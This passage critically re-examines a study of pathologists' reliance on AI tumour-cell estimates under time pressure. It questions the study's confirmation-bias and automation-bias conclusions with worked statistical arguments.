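*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* tests the same estimates for confirmation bias, which here means accepting wrong advice more readily when it resembles one's own mistake. Rosbach and colleagues selected cases in which the expert's first and final estimates and the AI's estimate all erred in the same direction. They then related the first estimate's distance from the advice to the final estimate's distance from it. The slope was 0.65 without the timer and 0.56 with it, and they conclude that time pressure appeared to weaken confirmation bias even as it increased reliance on the AI.

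These two conclusions may describe a single change. If a person always moves the same share w of the way towards the advice, their final estimate is 1 − w times as far from the advice as their first. A slope of 0.65 corresponds to a weight of 0.35, and a slope of 0.56 to a weight of 0.44. Giving the advice more weight therefore lowers the slope without any change in how people treat advice that confirms their view. Rosbach and colleagues recognise that a fixed weight could produce such a slope. They ran a second analysis comparing advice close to the first estimate with advice far from it, but didn't split it by time pressure. The drop in the slope is also only about one and a half standard errors.

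### How often wrong advice won, and how far off it led

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25%. They counted a case of automation bias when an expert who had given a correct estimate alone gave a wrong one when the AI's advice was wrong. This happened in 38 of 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, and equally often with and without the timer.

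That 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. Wrong advice must have misled a higher share of the experts whose first estimates were correct. If the timer reduced the number of correct first estimates, that share could have risen under time pressure, as it may have in the face experiment, even though experts were misled in 19 cases in each condition.

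The advice may not have caused all 38 cases. An expert who estimates 28% one month and 23% the next may have crossed the 25% threshold by chance, but the case counts as automation bias if the AI's estimate also happened to be below 25%. In another 29 cases, the AI was right and the expert moved from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one. So although the AI reduced the average error, experts who moved to its side of the threshold were more often wrong to do so than right.

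The number of overturned estimates can stay the same while the resulting errors grow. Suppose the true value is 40%, an expert alone estimates 35%, and the AI's estimate is 5%. Moving halfway to the AI's figure gives 20%, an error of 20 points. Moving 70% of the way gives 14%, an error of 26 points. Both final estimates are below the threshold, so each counts as one overturned estimate.

Rosbach and colleagues believe that this happened under time pressure. In the overturned cases, the average error rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points and the weight given to the advice rose from 0.58 to 0.65. They did not test either difference statistically because there were so few cases. With 19 cases in each condition and standard deviations of 17 and 21 points, the difference in error has a standard error of about six points. A gap of eight points could easily arise by chance, for example if the AI was far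 off on the images in a few of the timed cases. The difference in weight is smaller than its standard error.

The effect of the larger errors would depend on how the laboratory uses the estimate. If it only has to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour cells for sequencing, estimates of 20% and 14% lead to the same wrong decision. If it uses the percentage in a further calculation, such as how much cancer remains after treatment, the 14% estimate does more harm.
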